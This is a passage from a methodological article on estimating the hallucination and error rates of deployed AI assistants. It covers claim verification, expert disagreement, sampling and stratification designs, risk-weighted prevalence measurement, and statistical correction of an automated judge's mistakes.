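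Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the best system tested at the time, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a rate of 38.2%. On the research questions, only 7.0% of the claims from Opus 4.5 with search had a faulty reference, but for 29.5% the source didn't support the content. In most of its remaining errors, therefore, the model cited a real paper for something that wasn't in it. A checker that only confirms that a paper exists would miss these errors.

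This 30% does not estimate how often such systems are wrong in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions and their judge counts a partly supported claim as a failure. The judge rejected one reference because the model gave the article's pages as 637 to 644 instead of 637 to 645. The average also mixes units, since the programming figure is a share of responses and the other three are shares of claims. This matters little for Opus 4.5 with search, whose four figures all lie between 29% and 33%, but the figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking with search range from 15.8% in programming to 52.6% on research questions, so its average does not represent its performance in either area.

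### Claims that nobody can settle

In the Marlow Bay example, suppose the checker finds a local history page that confirms that Lind designed both buildings and gives 1934 as the year the library opened. No page gives the number of books. The library's website lists it as closed on Sundays, but the user asked in August, when summer hours may have applied, and nobody saved the August page. Two claims are true, one is false and two are undecidable.

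The table shows three ways to turn these verdicts into a rate. The last column applies them to an invented sample of 1,000 claims, in which the checker finds 12 false and can't decide on 80.

| Undecidable claims | The library answer | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 60% (3 of 5) | 9.2% |
| Left out | 33% (1 of 3) | 1.3% |
| Count as correct | 20% (1 of 5) | 1.2% |

How undecidable claims are counted affects the error rate more per answer than per claim. If each answer contains five independent claims, the share of answers with at least one error is 5.9% when undecidable claims count as correct and 38% when they count as errors.

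The ranking of two models can also change with how undecidable claims are counted. Suppose model A makes 30 false and 20 undecidable claims in every 1,000, and model B makes 20 false and 60 undecidable. Model B has the lower error rate if undecidable claims count as correct or are excluded, but the higher one (8% against 5%) if they count as errors.

Leaving out undecidable claims assumes that they are false as often as the others, which probably underestimates how many are false. In a separate experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to guess about obscure artworks and papers but more often abstained when the item was made up. Obscure subjects are also the ones on which a checker finds the least evidence. If half of the 80 undecidable claims were false, the rate would be 5.2%. Counting them all as errors overstates the rate, especially for an assistant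 that answers questions about a company's internal affairs, which no web search can confirm.

Published methods differ in how they treat claims that can't be verified. *FActScore* gives no credit for a claim that its source doesn't mention, and Huang and colleagues merge "inconclusive" with "contradictory". For open-ended questions, OpenAI had its model o3 mark each claim as true, false or unsure. Fan and colleagues tell their judge to count a source it can't locate as a hallucination, but not a source behind a blocked page. The exception for blocked pages could benefit a model that cites many paywalled pages.

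Ideally, an operator publishes all three counts. In the example, if the true and false verdicts are correct, the real rate is between 1.2% and 9.2%. To narrow the range, the operator could pick 40 of the 80 undecidable claims at random and pay someone to check them, for instance by phoning the library.

### The supplied document as the reference

When an assistant works from a document, such as a contract or a meeting transcript, evaluators can check its answer against that document instead of a reference answer, without searching for other evidence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, applied this method to notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. They recruited 50 doctors and had two of them compare each sentence of a note with the transcript, while a senior clinician settled disagreements.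 Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) had no basis in the transcript. The doctors classed 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

The error rate is much higher per note than per sentence. The 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if errors were independent, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. If no note had more than one, 42% would contain an error.

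The 1.47% rate comes from 18 experiments on the same 25 transcripts, so it also doesn't describe any single product. One failed experiment, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54 of the 191 errors, while two of the better prompts produced only a few errors each. The preprint by Asgari and colleagues lists them as working at Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's own product, so they had a commercial interest in a low rate, although their method was unusually thorough. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, found published hallucination rates for medical summaries ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%.

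This method tests whether the transcript supports the note, so a note passes if it repeats a dose that speech recognition got wrong, and counts as a hallucination if it gives the dose the doctor actually prescribed. Checking a note's sentences also can't reveal omissions, so the doctors went through the transcripts too. They found that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences, and that one in six of these omissions was major.

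GOV.UK Chat, a live public service, uses the same approach. It draws only on guidance published on the government's website, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, though the agency does not give the split between them. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, but defines factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK pages. That is a sensible target for a government, but it would not reveal an error in the published guidance.

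The other 10% are not all hallucinations. The agency explains that an answer marked inaccurate often covers only part of the question. The assistant also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer.

When LITRG tried the public version in May 2026, it found lower accuracy on tax questions, though it used a small sample and published no rate. In one case, the assistant told a user who planned to give a house to a sister that no capital gains tax would be due. But tax may be due, because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. The pension answer is harder to score. After the first line, it included advice to check whether income was over the threshold and a link to the right page, so an evaluator who reads all of it might pass it, but a user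 who stops after the first line may be misled.

### Experts and their disagreements

If no document settles the matter, an operator can ask people who know the subject, but this is slow. Two postgraduate students needed around 10 hours to extract and check just over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, because they had to understand the cited papers first. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. Some disagreements came from carelessness, such as when one of them failed to check a detail of a reference. But they differed on content mainly because one wanted to see the claim's own terms in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. A written rule agreed before the marking starts might remove that kind of disagreement, but adding more experts would not.

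When several experts check an answer, the operator also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Two well-known collections of labelled news summaries use different rules. In the standard version of SummEval, a summary counts as sound only if all three experts gave it the top score for consistency. In QAGS-C, a sentence counts as sound if two of the three experts accepted it, and a summary counts as sound if all its sentences do.

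The rule for combining experts' judgments can matter more than their skill. Suppose that 6% of answers are wrong, and that each of three experts independently flags 5% of the sound answers and misses 30% of the wrong ones. If one objection is enough, the panel flags $1-0.95^3 \approx 14\%$ of the sound answers and $1-0.3^3 \approx 97\%$ of the wrong ones, and reports an error rate of 19%. If it takes two objections, the panel flags 0.7% of the sound answers and 78% of the wrong ones, and reports 5.4%. The second estimate is close to the true 6% only because the false alarms partly offset the missed errors. For a medical product, where missing an error is worse than rechecking a sound answer, the first rule may still be better for finding errors, even though it badly overestimates how common they are.

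### Complaints and later outcomes

User complaints are a poor measure of the error rate, even though users sometimes know the truth when the evaluator doesn't, or learn it later. Of the invented assistant's million monthly answers, 60,000 contain an error. If 2% of the people who receive a wrong answer complain, and 0.2% of those who receive a right one do, the operator gets 1,200 justified complaints and 1,880 unjustified ones. The justified complaints cover only 2% of the errors. The number of complaints would also fall if the assistant became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

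Satisfaction surveys don't measure accuracy. The Government Digital Service has assessed the two separately since its first pilot, when it surveyed users and had experts assess a sample of answers (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). Nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful, and 73% said the same of the version in the government's app. The accuracy score rose by 14 points between the earliest test and the latest. The users and the product both changed, and the app study analysed only 45 survey responses, which gives a margin of about 13 points either way if the 73% comes from them. Even so, nobody could have inferred the improvement in accuracy from the users' ratings.

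Outcomes are more objective where they exist. If a model recommends installing a nonexistent software package, the command normally fails within seconds. But someone who relies on a model's tax advice when giving a house to a sister may not hear from the tax office for a year or more, and the operator will probably have replaced the model by then. Most answers never produce an outcome that anyone records. Even a recorded outcome doesn't prove whether the answer was right, since good medical advice sometimes precedes a bad result, and a user who received bad advice may have avoided harm by checking it elsewhere before acting.

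### Whether people are the gold standard

All of these methods rely on human judgement at some point, and researchers usually score an automatic judge by how often it agrees with people. This works only if the human judgements are correct. Even SimpleQA, whose questions have short, settled answers, has an estimated error rate of about 3% in its answer key.

Huang and colleagues tested how well PhD-level specialists could check claims from AI-written reports on research questions the specialists had chosen in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, 120 of which contained an error they had planted. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests. They judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The result implies that they missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors. Their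 overall accuracy might well be higher in ordinary text, where more of the claims are true, but they would presumably still miss many of the errors.

OpenAI validated its GPT-5 grader less directly. People agreed with the grader on 75% of claims, but they assessed only claims it had already extracted, so the test doesn't measure how many it missed. Agreement of 75% is also low if the sample resembled ChatGPT traffic, where the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims as wrong. Someone who approved every claim in such a sample without reading any would have agreed with the grader at least 87% of the time. OpenAI most likely gave people a sample with many more flagged claims than usual, but its system card doesn't report the sample's size or make-up.

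Agreement also can't show who is right. Suppose the grader and the people disagree on 25 of 100 claims, and the grader is right on 20 of those. If both are right about the other 75, the grader is 95% accurate and the people are 80% accurate. If both are wrong about 10 of the 75, the figures are 85% and 70%. These two cases look the same in an inspection that covers only the disagreements, such as the one that led OpenAI to trust its grader.

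In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked the human labels in QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary against its article, and two people reviewed the cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. When the two models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases for QAGS-C (71%, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 86%) and 55 of 63 for SummEval (87%, with an interval of roughly 77% to 93%).

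Across the two collections, the reviewers agreed with the models in 43 of 44 cases when both models had flagged a summary that the original experts had passed, but in only 27 of 40 when both models had passed a summary that the experts had flagged. The experts may have overlooked real errors, as the specialists did in the study by Huang and colleagues. But the reviewers may simply have been inclined to agree whenever a summary was flagged, since they labelled 107 of the 141 disputed summaries as hallucinated.

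The design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Both reviewers were authors of the study, and they saw each model's verdict with its reasons and the exact words it flagged, but no reasons for the original label. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a vote of five labels, two of which came from the models. When the two models agreed, one reviewer's vote was enough to give them a majority. The study is good evidence that the old labels contain errors, but weaker evidence of how many.

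Huang and colleagues provide better evidence on how far a model's verdict sways people, because they knew the right answers to their hidden claims. Experts gave their own verdicts, then saw the verdicts and reasons of a series of checking agents and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three such rounds. In a breakdown of how verdicts changed, the expert had been right and the agent wrong in 16.1% of cases, and the expert gave way in about one in six of these (2.8% of all cases). Experts who had been wrong accepted a correct agent's verdict about four times in five. The agents therefore helped much more than they harmed, though less accurate agents might not have. In the 11.2% of cases where expert and agent had both been wrong, the expert's verdict stayed wrong after the review.

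A judge can miss errors that it shares with the model it marks. Two models trained on much the same text may have learned the same popular misconception, and a judge that searches the web may find the same incorrect page as the assistant did. Suppose two assistants each give wrong answers 6% of the time. If a judge from the same family as the first misses 30% of its errors and only 10% of the second's, the measured rates are 4.2% and 5.4%, and the first assistant looks more accurate when it isn't. An operator can correct statistically for a judge's known mistakes, but not for those that the people who supplied the labels also made.

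With little effort, an operator can have people record a verdict before they see the judge's, use a judge from a different developer, and send a random share of the cases where the person and the judge agree to someone with better access to the facts. Planted errors like those Huang and colleagues used are especially helpful because the correct verdict on them doesn't depend on anyone's later opinion. However, they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes by itself.

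## Which conversations should be sampled?

Even a perfect checker gives a misleading error rate if the sampled conversations are unrepresentative. The usual starting point is a simple random sample, which gives every answer in the log the same chance of selection. The error rate in the sample then estimates the rate across the whole log. That estimate applies to the whole service only if the log covers all of its traffic, and to next month only if the traffic and the system stay much the same.

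### Messages, conversations and users

An operator can sample answers, conversations or users, and these designs estimate different quantities. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations have one answer and half have nine, and 4% of answers in the short conversations and 10% in the long ones are wrong. A random sample of answers gives an error rate of 9.4%, since nine in ten answers come from long conversations. Sampling conversations at random and then one answer from each gives 7%. Sampling conversations and counting those with at least one error gives about 33%, if errors are independent. To recover 9.4% from the one-answer-per-conversation sample, the operator has to weight each answer by the number of answers in its conversation.

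Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, randomly sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. They weighted the results to match each day's message volume, which would not by itself correct the underrepresentation of messages from long conversations. They also drew two samples from a subset of about 130,000 users, one in proportion to how much each person wrote and the other with at most six messages per person.

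Sampling users rather than answers matters most when a few people account for much of the traffic. In the earlier example of heavy and light users, a random sample of answers would estimate the 6% rate, while taking one answer from each of a random sample of users would estimate the 9.9% rate. The unit counted can also change how common a rare problem seems. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages showed signs of a problem such as psychosis or mania. A user counts as affected after one such message, however many others they send that week.

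It is tempting to check every answer in a conversation, because the checker has to read the context anyway. But answers in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the tenth adds less information than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of answers checked per conversation and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With ten answers from each of 100 conversations and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 2.8. The 1,000 answers are then worth about 360 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.5 points to 2.5. Two answers from each of 300 conversations would be worth 500 independent ones, with 40% fewer answers to check.

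The analysis has to allow for any grouping in the sample, or the interval will be too narrow. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how six models respond to different follow-up prompts about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. One part of the study had 300 model-question pairs but only 112 different questions, so Crayton calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions instead of single responses.

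### Conversations missing from the log

Operators rarely sample from all their traffic. Chatterji and colleagues left out people who had opted out of model training, people who gave their age as under 18, deleted chats, banned or deactivated accounts, logged-out users, and all business, enterprise and education plans. OpenAI based the traffic estimates in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) only on text-only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.

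Most of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but they can bias the measured error rate. The bias equals the missing share of traffic multiplied by the difference in error rates between the missing and sampled traffic. If the sample covers 70% of the traffic and finds a 6% error rate, and the other 30% has a 9% error rate, the true overall rate is 6.9%. Checking more answers from the same 70% won't reveal the bias. If the operator knows nothing about the missing traffic, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.2% to 34.2%.

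People may delete a chat because it was about their health or a legal problem, and enterprise customers probably ask about internal documents more than consumers do. Language is a particular problem for fairness, because if the checkers read only English, the sample excludes many of the users for whom the assistant might work worst. An operator can at least compare the included and excluded traffic on attributes it is allowed to use, such as language and conversation length. It should also define the target quantity to cover only the kind of traffic it sampled, for instance "text answers to logged-in consumers who allow data use".

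### Changes over time

The mix of requests also changes. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing requests fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Suppose an assistant's answers are wrong 4% of the time on writing, 12% on information and 6% on everything else. That shift would raise its overall error rate from 6.1% to 7.0%, even if the model stayed the same.

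A sample from a single week may be unrepresentative because what people ask changes over time. About 10% of ChatGPT messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and there are presumably fewer of these in the school holidays. Media requests spiked in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image generation. Operators can avoid this problem by spreading the checks over every day of the period being measured. To compare two months, they can also weight each topic by its share in a fixed reference month, which separates a change in the assistant's accuracy from a change in what people ask. The unadjusted rate is still worth publishing because users experience both changes.

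### How many checks a rare error needs

Dangerous errors may be far less common than errors in general. In one version of the invented assistant, 0.1% of the month's million answers contained a dangerous error. A random sample of 1,000 answers would include no dangerous errors 37% of the time.

Finding no errors therefore doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks find nothing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

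$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is the upper end of a 95% bound. After 300 checks without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%. After 15,000 it could be 0.02%, or 200 answers a month for this assistant. As *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, people use these models so much that events nobody saw in development are likely to become prominent after release.

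Estimating a rare rate takes more checks than showing that it is below some limit. For a margin of error equal to a fraction $r$ of the rate itself,

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2}{r^2\,p}.$$

Estimating a 0.1% rate to within half its value ($r = 0.5$) takes about 15,000 checks ($n$). Such a sample contains only about 15 errors, and precision depends mostly on the number of errors. A margin of one-tenth of the rate would require about 384 errors, and so about 384,000 checks. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. Estimating that rate to within half its value takes about 180,000 turns.

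Some recent methods reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the chance of a rare answer to a given question, which is different from the rate across all of a deployment's conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) separates variation in the questions people ask from variation in a model's answers to one question, and estimates the chance of a harmful answer to a given question. For some questions, a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. The method samples from a second model that produces harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates sampling on partly written answers that seem to be leading to the rare event. In its example, an event with a chance of about 1 in 100,000 may need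 a million ordinary samples. These methods could show that a particular medical question is dangerous, but an operator would still need to know how often users ask it.

### Sampling some answers more heavily

An operator that knows where errors are likely can check more answers there, as long as it corrects for the oversampling afterwards. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups, or strata, samples answers at random within each, and weights each stratum's result by its share of the traffic.

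Suppose 10% of the invented assistant's answers concern medicine or law, and 24% of these contain an error, compared with 4% of the rest. The overall rate is $0.1 \times 24\% + 0.9 \times 4\% = 6\%$. The operator checks 500 answers from each stratum and finds 120 errors in the first and 20 in the second. If it combines the samples without weighting each stratum by its share of all answers, it reports 140 errors in 1,000 answers, or 14%, more than twice the true rate.

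The correction gives each checked answer a weight of $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is its probability of selection:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i},$$

with $y_i = 1$ for an answer with an error and 0 otherwise. Each medical or legal answer had a 1-in-200 chance of selection, so it stands for 200 answers. Each of the others stands for 1,800. The estimated total is $120 \times 200 + 20 \times 1{,}800 = 60{,}000$ errors, which is 6% of the million.

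This design's overall margin of error is 1.6 points, slightly worse than the 1.5 points of a simple random sample. But it cuts the margin for medical and legal answers from about 8 points to 4, which may matter more to the operator. Checking about 200 medical and legal answers and 800 others would reduce the overall margin to 1.4 points.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested software that removes racial cues from documents used in charging decisions. The design called for human review of 80 of 2,081 short documents and 20 of 2,798 long ones, which gave each sampled short document a weight of about 26 and each long one a weight of about 140. Each document was drawn independently, so the final sample had 78 short and 25 long documents. Short documents made up 76% of the sample but only 43% of the population, so an unweighted average would mostly have reflected the short documents.

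The strata don't have to predict errors well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by the model's reported confidence. If the model is overconfident, the grouping saves less work, but the estimate remains unbiased because outputs are sampled at random within each group and each group is weighted by its size.

For rare errors the savings can be large. Suppose a cheap risk model flags 5% of the invented assistant's answers, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 dangerous errors. The operator checks 6,750 answers:

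| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the month | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Answers checked | 2,000 | 4,750 |
| Dangerous errors found | 32 | 1 |
| Answers each check stands for | 25 | 200 |
| Estimated dangerous errors | 800 | 200 |

The weighted estimate is 0.1%, plus or minus just under 0.05 percentage points, and it takes fewer than half the checks that a simple random sample would need for the same margin. Without the weights, the operator would report 33 errors in 6,750 answers, or 0.49%, which is nearly five times the weighted estimate. The unweighted figure would also depend on how many flagged answers the operator checked. If that number rose from 2,000 to 4,000 next month, the figure would rise to 0.74%, even though the assistant was no more dangerous.

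The single error among the unflagged answers accounts for a fifth of the estimate. By chance, the operator could easily have found none and reported 0.08%, or found two and reported 0.12%. Skipping the unflagged answers to save money would be a mistake, because the operator would then never learn about the 200 errors that the risk model misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a model misses 55% of the postings it should label. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 of these misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on them. The paper recommends sampling unflagged items where misses are most likely.

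### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has used this approach daily for more than a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Estimating the rate of false answers poses the same sampling problem.

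Each item $j$ gets a sampling weight based on its number of views $C_j$ that day and a risk score $s_j$ from the company's existing safety models:

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon).$$

The settings $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps low-risk items from having no chance at all. An item without a score gets a substitute, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sample. The probability of selecting item $j$ on each draw, $p_j$, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. A language model then reads each sampled item with a written policy and labels it as violating ($Y_i = 1$) or not ($Y_i = 0$). The estimate is

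$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_i C_i/p_i},$$

which statisticians call the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. It is the earlier weighted average with views added. For a chat answer that only one person reads, $C_i$ is 1. The risk score affects which items the judge reads but not how it labels them, so a worse score should widen the interval without shifting the estimate. When Pinterest updates its risk model, it checks this by comparing estimates from the old and new scores.

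With the same number of labels, risk-weighted samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as samples weighted by views alone. Precision doesn't improve by the same factor. In the invented example, the risk-weighted sample contained nearly five times as many dangerous errors as a random sample of the same size would, but it was only as precise as a random sample two and a half times as large. Dobi and colleagues show narrower intervals and negligible bias in a simulation of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations. But the violations had an average risk score of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for other items. Few operators are likely to have a score that separates false answers from true ones so well.

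Before launching a measurement, Pinterest tests the judge on items labelled by policy experts. After launch, it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and repeats the expert test on fresh items. The judge's accuracy was within about 3.2%, in relative terms, of the human reviewers' accuracy. This supports replacing the reviewers with the judge, but gives less assurance that the measured rate is right. If 0.1% of items are violations and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, the apparent rate is about 0.6%. Pinterest monitors such errors but prefers not to correct its main figure for them.

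Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in these policy areas, enough to detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the average rate. Dobi and colleagues note that in many areas, day-to-day changes come more from the judge's decisions and shifts in topic than from sampling error. Labeling more items wouldn't reduce the changes from either source.

### Deliberately hard samples

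Risk-weighted sampling selects difficult cases more often and records how much more often, so the results can be reweighted to estimate a production rate. Most hard test sets have no such record, so their results can't be converted in this way. Failure rates on hard prompts can be far higher than in production. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card, the model broke the harassment policy on 17.8% of a set of challenging prompts, but OpenAI estimated that it would do so in only about 0.056% of turns in ordinary traffic, roughly 300 times less often.

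OpenAI also used a hard set of conversations to test the factual accuracy of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Users of earlier models had flagged these conversations, and OpenAI warns in all three cards that they are not typical of production traffic.

Such a set can show whether a new model has fixed old faults, and some comparisons need far fewer answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in errors, an operator needs about 3,500 answers per model if the error rate starts at 6%, but only about 170 if it starts at 60%. The smaller sample is useful only if the improvement on the hard set resembles the improvement elsewhere. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, for example, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant reduced hallucinated claims by 52.5% on high-stakes prompts but by 37.3% on user-flagged conversations.

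Users can flag only the errors they notice. Suppose that of the invented assistant's 60,000 wrong answers, 20,000 contain an error the user can easily spot, such as a broken link or a wrong fact about their own town. Users flag 5% of these and 0.1% of the other 40,000, so the flagged set has 1,000 noticeable errors and 40 others. A new model that fixes half of the noticeable errors and nothing else would reduce errors by 48% on the flagged set but by 17% across all traffic. The errors it leaves could well be the more harmful ones, since a user who doesn't notice a mistake may act on it.

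Choosing prompts because an older model failed on them also favours the newer model. Suppose two models each get 6% of prompts wrong, including 3% that both get wrong. On a set made from the old model's failures, the old model is wrong every time and the new one half the time, although they are equally accurate overall. Having the old model answer again removes the part of this gap due to chance, but the old model will still fail where it lacks the knowledge. A set made from the new model's failures would favour the old one just as much.

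OpenAI acknowledges this effect in Astra's tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The same may apply to the factuality tests, depending on which models produced the flagged conversations. If many came from GPT-5.5, that could partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol improved more on the flagged errors than on errors overall. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning, and selection could explain some of that difference too. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that the card doesn't give the number of test items for its internal hallucination benchmark.

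Oversampling difficult cases can even reverse a comparison. Crayton compared how often two kinds of follow-up prompt led models to make unsupported claims. The rate for the first kind was 22.9 points higher in an ordinary sample but 19.0 points lower in a sample rich in difficult cases. Crayton gives no confidence intervals for these figures and does not treat them as estimates of the prompts' effects.

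Hard cases also affect how accurate the judge appears. For one prompt type, a second language model agreed with 66.7% of the judge's flags in the hard sample and with 23 of 24 (95.8%) in the ordinary one. If an operator tests its judge only on difficult answers, the error rates it measures may therefore be wrong for correcting results from ordinary traffic.

Operators can still use flagged conversations to estimate a production rate if they treat them as a separate stratum. If users flag 3,000 of a month's one million answers, the operator could check 300 of the flagged answers, count each as 10, and draw the rest of its sample from the other 997,000.

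## How can a rate be corrected for the judge's mistakes?

Even a well-drawn sample gives a biased rate if the judge makes mistakes. An operator can correct this bias by having people label some of the answers that the judge has labelled. These answers, called the calibration set, show how often the judge errs, assuming the human labels are correct.

### From the judge's rate to the true rate

A judge can miss a hallucinated answer or flag a sound one. Its sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity ($Sp$) is the share of sound answers that it passes. If a proportion $\theta$ of all answers are hallucinated, the judge reports an apparent rate of

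$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta).$$

Suppose the invented assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 600 of 10,000 answers contain an error. The judge flags 480 of those 600 answers and 470 of the 9,400 without an error, so the measured rate is 9.5% instead of the true 6%. Almost half of the flags are false alarms because answers without an error are much more common than answers with one.

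Solving the equation for the true rate gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-(1-Sp)}{Se+Sp-1} = \frac{0.095-0.05}{0.75} = 0.06.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator is the apparent rate minus what that rate would be if every answer were sound. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is how much the apparent rate would rise if the true rate went from 0 to 100%. A perfect judge has a $J$ of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has a $J$ of 0.

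The raw rate also understates progress. If the assistant's true rate fell from 6% to 4%, the judge's figure would fall from 9.5% to 8.0%, so a one-third improvement would look like one-sixth. This judge overstates any true rate below 20% and understates any above it.

### What the correction costs

An operator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the margin of error. Their formulas treat a correct answer as the positive class, so sensitivity and specificity swap places. In the terms used here, and leaving out a small-sample adjustment, the standard error is

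$$SE = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judged answers, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of sound and hallucinated answers in the calibration set.

With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 200 sound and 200 hallucinated answers, the 95% interval is 6% plus or minus 3.9 points. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 95% of the variance. On average, the judge would flag 10 of the 200 sound answers, but by chance it might flag 4 or 16, making the corrected rate 9.6% or 2.1%. Judging a million answers instead of 10,000 would only reduce the margin from 3.9 points to 3.8.

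Sound answers should therefore get most of the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge, the best split is roughly

$$\frac{m_1}{m_0} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}\sqrt{\frac{1-Se}{1-Sp}}.$$

They suggest a pilot of about 10 answers of each kind to get first estimates of the judge's errors. In the example, the ratio of hallucinated to sound answers to label is 0.21, so 400 labels should cover about 70 hallucinated and 330 sound answers. This reduces the margin to 3.1 points.

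Nobody knows which answers are hallucinated until someone has checked them. At a rate of 6%, an operator has to check about 3,300 random answers to find 200 hallucinated ones, and those labels alone would give the rate with a margin of error of 0.8 points. Checking only the answers that the judge flagged is faster, since about half of them are hallucinated. But the judge has caught every error found this way, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The operator therefore also has to check some unflagged answers and weight each answer by the inverse of its chance of selection.

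*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a classifier to find police crash reports that mention pregnancy, then samples by the classifier's verdict and weights the results in this way. Only about one report in a thousand is a real case, so even slightly imperfect specificity would produce more false positives than true ones. The paper therefore applies the correction only within the group of reports the classifier flagged, where the apparent rate is about a thousand times higher. An operator could do the same for dangerous errors, but would need a separate check for those outside the flagged group.

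Correcting a rate with a small calibration set can give an impossible result, such as a rate below zero. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, counted how often four models recommended items that were not in a given catalogue. For a film catalogue, the rates were 0.6% to 2.7% before correction, and three of the four were negative after it. Ravikumar blames the calibration set, which had only three titles from outside the catalogue. But the published error figures also imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 calibration titles that were in the catalogue. Subtracting the resulting false-alarm rate of 2.5% is enough to make three of the four rates negative. Without that one mistake, the correction would have subtracted nothing.

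Crayton had 48 calibration responses for each of two prompts. The automatic scorer put the difference in unsupported claims at 11.3 points, and the corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. As a stronger check, the language model that supplied the reference labels also labelled all 300 matched pairs of responses directly, which gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

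With few labels, the corrected rate can be further from the truth on average than the raw rate. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that epidemiologists have known this since 2003. In the invented example, it happens with fewer than about 60 labels of each kind. Even then, the raw rate is misleading, because its narrow interval around 9.5% excludes the true rate of 6%.

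### Prediction-powered inference

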